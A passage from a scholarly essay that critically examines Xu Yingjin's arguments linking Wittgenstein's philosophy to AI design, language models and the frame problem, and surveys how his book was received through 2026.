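For the second sense, Xu cites §265, where Wittgenstein imagines someone checking a train's departure time by remembering the timetable. This memory can't confirm the time unless something outside memory can show that it is right. For the fourth, Xu cites §253, where Wittgenstein uses Siamese twins to question the idea that a pain must belong to one body.

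Xu concludes that Wittgensteinians should look for the schools of AI that suit them instead of treating the whole field as hostile. That is good advice, but neither of the schools he discusses agrees with Wittgenstein throughout. Symbolic systems are externalist about meaning and close to internalist about justification, while networks are the reverse. Even the symbolic school's agreement with Wittgenstein about meaning is limited, because a programmer who decides what a symbol stands for is a poor substitute for a community of speakers.

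Proudfoot also has a reply that doesn't depend on where thinking happens. Suppose a scientist could watch what goes on in the pupil's brain when he grasps "+2", a physical process that anyone could inspect. If the pupil then wrote 1004, his teacher would say that he hadn't understood, whatever the scientist had seen. A functionalist can add that the role of a brain state includes what the pupil goes on to write, but must then say which of the pupil's answers are mistakes, and so faces the problem of correctness again.

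### The test from *On Certainty*

If AI is possible, Wittgenstein's ideas can still help to judge particular designs. Xu's test, which he drew from the river image, is that a system should respond to context, and stay compact and fast by not representing masses of truisms. In 2014 he applied this test to the common sense law of inertia, Bayesian networks and connectionism.

The law of inertia makes a system much more compact. In the household robot example, one default replaces 99,500 frame axioms. But the default is the same everywhere. A cup left on a table will probably be there an hour later, but the coffee in it won't be hot. So the programmer has to write exceptions, and to do this well he must foresee the contexts in which they matter. The law can also be slow to apply. A program that carries 1,000 facts through 50 steps one at a time makes 50,000 updates, nearly all of which only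 record that nothing changed.

Bayesian networks are compact as well. Twenty yes-or-no events have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, but if no event has more than three direct causes, a network needs at most 20 × 2³ = 160 probabilities. The weakness of these networks is that their list of events is fixed. A network that explains wet grass only by rain or a sprinkler will attribute it to one of them when a pipe bursts. Some programs can learn the arrows from data, but usually the designer still has to supply the list, and so decides in advance where Wittgenstein's river bed will be.

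Connectionist systems seem to pass Xu's test most easily, because they contain no written truisms. Language models strengthen the case for connectionism, since they now do better than symbolic methods at commonsense reasoning, as Xu and Zhou found. They are also sensitive to context, because they compute what a word contributes from the words around it, and so treat "bank" differently in "a steep bank" and "the bank is closed". Yet they are far from compact, with billions of adjustable numbers, and they can produce endless truisms on request. It seems that a system can absorb a vast stock of truisms and still respond to context, so Xu's test is more convincing if it forbids a system only from going through them one by one.

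### Schemas and the place of meaning

In 2017 Xu proposed cognitive linguistics as a bridge between Wittgenstein and AI. Cognitive linguists start from meaning, whereas Noam Chomsky treated grammar as a separate system. They also think a word's meaning draws on general knowledge and depends on the speaker's point of view, and Xu finds much the same ideas in Wittgenstein.

He had a practical reason too, since researchers had already developed family resemblance into theories that a computer could use. Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy logic lets something belong to a category to a degree. In Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory, membership depends on closeness to a typical case, so a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin. In exemplar theory, people compare a new case with ones they remember. Xu presents it as a computational model that came out of prototype theory, but it is arguably closer to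 Wittgenstein than prototype theory is. Chess and a child's ball game can each resemble some game a person remembers, even if no typical game resembles both.

Xu uses the linguist Ronald Langacker's schemas to represent Wittgenstein's "grammar", which means the ways people use a word. A schema is a template that speakers form from what several instances have in common. Xu and Chen later gave the example of "enter", in which an object follows a path and ends up inside a container. They argue that a bat, which navigates by echoes, could share this schema with a pigeon, which follows magnetic fields, and that a robot with unfamiliar sensors could therefore understand the word too.

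This works well for "enter", but Wittgenstein argued that games have no such common template. Xu can say that schemas hold by degrees and change as speakers meet new uses, but showing how that works would still take a program. In 2017 he thought NARS was the most suitable platform he knew of, and he left the technical details to another paper. Five years later he and Chen wrote that nobody had a mature method for turning schemas into algorithms.

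The bridge also exposes a conflict in Xu's own work. In 2012 he defended semantic internalism, the view that a word like "bird" gets its meaning from its place among the system's other terms. In 2017 he wrote that Wittgenstein would deny this, because meaning belongs to a social network and not to individual minds. He partly answers the conflict with a compromise from Langacker, who rejects both extremes but places meaning mainly in "the conceptualizing activity of individual speakers". Xu admits that Wittgenstein would want the community to have a larger role, but he calls the difference minor and says that no workable computer model could start from meanings spread over a whole community.

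That is a reason to build a model in a certain way, but it doesn't show where meaning is. Xu could say that a system forms its own links between words while other speakers decide whether it uses the words correctly. This view would fit both NARS and Wittgenstein quite well. But it would weaken his reply to Searle, since the internal links would no longer be enough for meaning.

Xu and Chen lean towards internalism again in 2022. They reject a "God's-eye view", in which programmers assume they already know enough about some part of the world. They favour a "mortal's-eye view", in which programmers know only how the system's symbols are connected. They fear that the God's-eye view would make some of the system's knowledge impossible to revise. But an externalist can think that "bird" refers to birds and still expect a system to have many false beliefs about them.

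### Language models and the complaints of 2022

Xu and Chen submitted their article in January 2021 and published it a year later, before the release of ChatGPT. They complained that companies built separate programs for translation, speech recognition and conversation, and they doubted that anyone would combine them in the foreseeable future. They also wrote that a program doesn't really use human language if it translates a text but can't explain it. A single language model now translates a text, explains the translation and answers questions about it.

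Xu and Chen argued that the meaning of metaphors, irony and puns depends on the present situation, so no program could learn it from masses of earlier text. But the success of current models with all three shows that a model can learn from earlier text how context affects meaning, and then apply this to a new remark. Their point about dialects and minority languages was stronger, because a language with little written text gives a model less to learn from.

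They also compared such systems to the moon, which only reflects the sun's light, and said that they could hardly produce suitable answers without the internet. Many models now run on a computer with no connection, but they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, while a person can pick up a dialect from a few teachers. This difference would still matter for explaining how people learn, even if a model scored well on a test of puns.

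Xu has since developed this side of his criticism. In his 2025 article *Reflections on the Empiricist Assumption of Large Language Models*, he compares the models' builders to David Hume, who thought that ideas come from simple impressions. Tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text, take the place of impressions, and statistics about tokens are supposed to yield meaning. Xu thinks this leaves out imagination and the higher levels of thought, and he attributes the models' false statements to that omission. In *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战*, an article on the Chinese language model DeepSeek, he calls the approach behind such models behaviourist and recommends functionalism. He suggests that a bias is a preconception that an agent keeps despite striking counterexamples, so how a system processes information matters more than what it says.

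These criticisms are hard to reconcile with what he and Chen wrote in 2022. They held that the ability to speak is both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. They said that if aliens talked with people for two hours in fluent English, Chinese and Japanese, nobody would have grounds to deny that they were intelligent. Language models can now hold such a conversation. Xu can accept that the models are intelligent, or he can give up the criterion and judge systems by how they work inside. His recent articles suggest the second choice. That brings him closer to the picture of thought that Proudfoot criticised and further from Wittgenstein's example of the builder, whose assistant shows that he understands by bringing the right stone.

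## How the book was received, from 2013 to 2026

The book won a prize within two years, but little has been published about its arguments. Most of the praise comes from Xu's own university, and the few responses from abroad are about his English articles.

### Recognition in China

In 2015 the book won first prize in what Fudan University calls the "National Science, History, and Philosophy Youth Book Award", probably an award for younger scholars in the history and philosophy of science. Fudan's profile of Xu doesn't give the award's Chinese name, who awarded it or the judges' reasons. The judges thought highly of the book, but they may not have agreed that Wittgenstein is a friend of AI, or that a program should learn Chinese from its characters.

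The same profile calls the book "the most comprehensive and in-depth study on the philosophy of AI in China". This is the judgement of Xu's employer, Fudan, which names no other books for comparison. The claim about breadth is plausible, since Xu's articles from that time range from ancient dictionaries to Bayesian networks. Depth is harder to judge without critical reviews. For example, the 2012 paper on characters contains a formula that gives the wrong result, which a careful reviewer might have caught.

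There is no readily available review of the book by another Chinese philosopher, or paper that accepts, amends or rejects one of its claims. Such work may well exist, but many Chinese journals are hard to search from outside China.

One of Xu Yingjin's later books did get a full review. East China Normal University's *Research output* lists an eleven-page article from 2019 on *How Can Materialists Speak of Norms* (2017) by Xu Zhu, a philosopher of action there. The title's question is close to the problem of rule-following: if everything is physical, what makes one response correct and another a mistake? Judging by its title, however, the review discusses the book in terms of materialism and historical materialism, Marx's theory of history. Xu Yingjin had already linked the two in a 2014 article, listed on his Chinese-language page at 复旦大学 (Fudan), which uses supervenience to explain how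 historical materialism can be a form of materialism. Three years later, he used the same notion to reconcile Wittgenstein with computing. So at least one colleague has examined Xu Yingjin's views on norms at length, though in a debate fairly remote from Wittgenstein and AI.

### The English collection of 2024

Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2025), in their *Introduction* to a two-volume collection on Wittgenstein and AI, call Shanker's 1998 monograph the last concentrated look at the topic. They overlook Xu's book, which appeared fifteen years later, most likely because it is in Chinese. The contributors may still have known of Xu, since his English articles had been in print for years.

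The editors say they are returning to the subject because both AI and Wittgenstein scholarship have changed, AI above all through big data and deep neural networks. Xu had already pointed to the changes in AI in 2016, and drew the stronger conclusion that Shanker's criticism applied only to older AI.

Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2024), in *Wittgenstein and AI (Volume I)*, also call the collection an "unprecedented" contribution to the question of what Wittgenstein's philosophy can offer AI. Xu had asked nearly the same question in the title of his 2014 article, but the collection covers much more than he did. Its first volume has chapters on language models, analogical reasoning and logic, and the second deals with values and governance. Proudfoot, one of the two critics Xu answered in 2017, contributed to the historical part.

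Citation counts are a poor guide to how many people have used Xu's work. In February 2026 the journal's website listed no citations of Xu's 2014 article or of the 2016 article in which Xu replied to Shanker. The count for the 2016 article is wrong, because Penco cites it. The site also recorded 1,704 accesses for the 2014 article and 1,172 for the 2016 one, though people who opened an article may not have engaged with it.

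### Penco and the role of context

Penco discusses Xu in one sentence of a literature survey. He lists Xu among the "compatibilists", who think Wittgenstein's philosophy and AI can go together, and reports Xu's reply to Shanker without saying whether it succeeds. Penco cites only Xu's 2016 article.

Penco is also a compatibilist, and his answer to Shanker is in one way more useful than Xu's. He reads the remark about "humans who calculate" as approval of Turing, who had compared his machines with a person following a procedure that others can share and check. If he is right, even the oldest kind of AI starts from a public procedure, and its defenders needn't concede it to Shanker, as Xu more or less did. But a machine running the procedure doesn't necessarily take part in the practice of checking it.

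Penco also says that every attempt at a Wittgensteinian view of AI has overlooked the variety of Wittgenstein's remarks on context. This is harsh on Xu, whose 2014 test required AI systems to respond to context, but Penco has a point about variety. Wittgenstein uses the word "context" for the sentence around a word, the conversation, the place and the wider circumstances in which people speak. In "Put it there", the earlier conversation settles what "it" is, the place settles where "there" is, and the circumstances settle whether the speaker is giving an order or rehearsing a play. A program without a camera could identify "it" but not "there". Xu's test requires only sensitivity to practical context, so it doesn't distinguish between these abilities.

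Penco thinks the AI work most like Wittgenstein's later philosophy is the theory of contexts that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, developed with colleagues. McCarthy treated each context as a small theory with its own axioms, objects and rules. No context ranks above the others, but some rules let a program carry a conclusion from one to another. Penco uses the example of a flight to show that no description of a situation is complete for every purpose. Normally a traveller needs only the timetable and a ticket. If she loses the ticket, she also needs to know how to replace it, and if the airline cancels the flight, she needs still more information.

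McCarthy's contexts weaken one of Xu's objections to symbolic AI. Xu's test counts against the law of inertia because the law applies the same default everywhere. With contexts, a programmer could let the default hold for furniture and fail for hot drinks. McCarthy and Saša Buvač had set out such a system by 1994. But someone still has to write the contexts, and the program still has to recognise which one it is in, which is the wider frame problem again.

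Penco's other example is SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd described in 1972. A user could talk to a simulated robot in a toy world of boxes, cubes and pyramids. An order made the robot move a block, a question produced an answer, and a statement added to the program's stored information. The meaning of a word was a procedure for finding the object it referred to. Penco sees a striking likeness to Wittgenstein's builders, who also use their words to do a job with a few kinds of object.

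The comparison shows that Xu's 2012 design leaves out orders and corrections. His program would learn from images and statements that birds fly, but nobody would tell it to fetch a bird and correct it when it came back with a bat. SHRDLU, forty years earlier, was closer to a language game in this respect, but only because Winograd had made its world so small that he could decide in advance what was in it.

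Penco also brings in Margaret Masterman, who had a better claim than Xu to be Wittgenstein's heir in computing. Wittgenstein chose five students for his *Blue Book* dictation in 1933–34, Masterman among them, and in 1955 she founded the Cambridge Language Research Unit. She worked with thesauri, which she treated as classified sets of contexts, and grouped the uses of an ambiguous word such as "bank" by the subjects people most often use it to discuss. Like Xu, she thought formal logic unsuited to this work and looked for meaning in the links between words.

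Masterman's successors used statistics to find clusters of related words in large collections of text, an approach Xu dislikes. Penco, following the philosopher Harry Halpin, traces the first web search engines to this research, and suggests that the way language models learn could be a realisation of Masterman's idea. If so, Xu can't easily use Wittgenstein to argue against systems trained on large amounts of text. If a word's meaning is its use, a large record of how people use it is an obvious place to look for that meaning. Xu could correctly answer that text preserves the words of a language game and loses most of the activity, but this objection also applies to his own dictionary.

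The two philosophers also draw different conclusions from language models. Penco argues that if thinking is operating with signs, and understanding a language is mastering a technique, it is very difficult to deny that current chatbots think. But he says their technique differs from the human one as an aeroplane's flight differs from a bird's. Children learn from little speech, with the help of their bodies, their emotions and what they see around them. Models learn from huge amounts of writing, including technical and literary texts, so they start with abstract ideas that children take years to reach. They also sort what they learn into patterns that even their programmers can't grasp.

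Xu and Chen likewise stressed how much human writing these systems need, but they used this to question whether the systems really handle language. Penco's position has aged better, because models still learn puns in an unusual way even as they get better at them. His argument is weaker where he follows Wittgenstein's suggestion that no technique can teach someone to judge whether another person's feelings are genuine. He mentions programs that analyze the pitch and tiny tremors of a voice for signs of feeling, and admits that the task may be simpler than language processing.

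### What Xu kept and what he changed

Xu continued his work on context in *Contextual Modeling* (《语境建模》, 2015), but he also looked beyond Wittgenstein. In 2018 he published an article in *Philosophical Forum* arguing that artificial general intelligence needs Edmund Husserl's notion of intentionality. Intentionality is the "aboutness" of a thought, as when someone thinks of a particular bird. Searle's complaint was that programs lack it. In 2012 Xu had answered Searle mainly with the links between a system's terms, so Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, gave him a new resource. Xu was also returning to the subject of his dissertation, phenomenology in Wittgenstein's middle period.

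Xu has kept his preference for learning from few examples. In the 2012 design, the program begins to learn the character for "bird" from two pictures. In 2024 Xu won a Berggruen prize for an essay on digital life from a Confucian perspective, which offers "small dataism" as a solution. The prize appears to be from the annual essay competition described in the Berggruen Institute's *2025 Berggruen Prize Essay Competition Winners*, in which two Chinese essays shared $50,000 in 2025. The essay's Confucian perspective departs from his earlier articles on AI, which rely on Wittgenstein and cognitive science.

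Xu's article on DeepSeek comes closer to the river image in *On Certainty*, though its subject is alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people want. Xu points out that people disagree about values, so a system has to protect harmless preconceptions that reflect different cultures while filtering out harmful biases. He wants to build it from cognitive modules that work together, which he considers very different from how language models work. The preconceptions resemble Wittgenstein's river bed. Xu uses "bias" to mean a preconception kept despite striking counterexamples, which would make it a part of the bed that should have moved.

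Wittgenstein's own example shows that this definition is too broad. Someone who seems to see three hands at the ends of their arms will sensibly doubt their eyes before they doubt that they have two hands. Keeping a belief despite a counterexample therefore can't be enough to make it a bias. Xu also needs a measure of how much support the belief had to begin with, which NARS already has in its confidence value.
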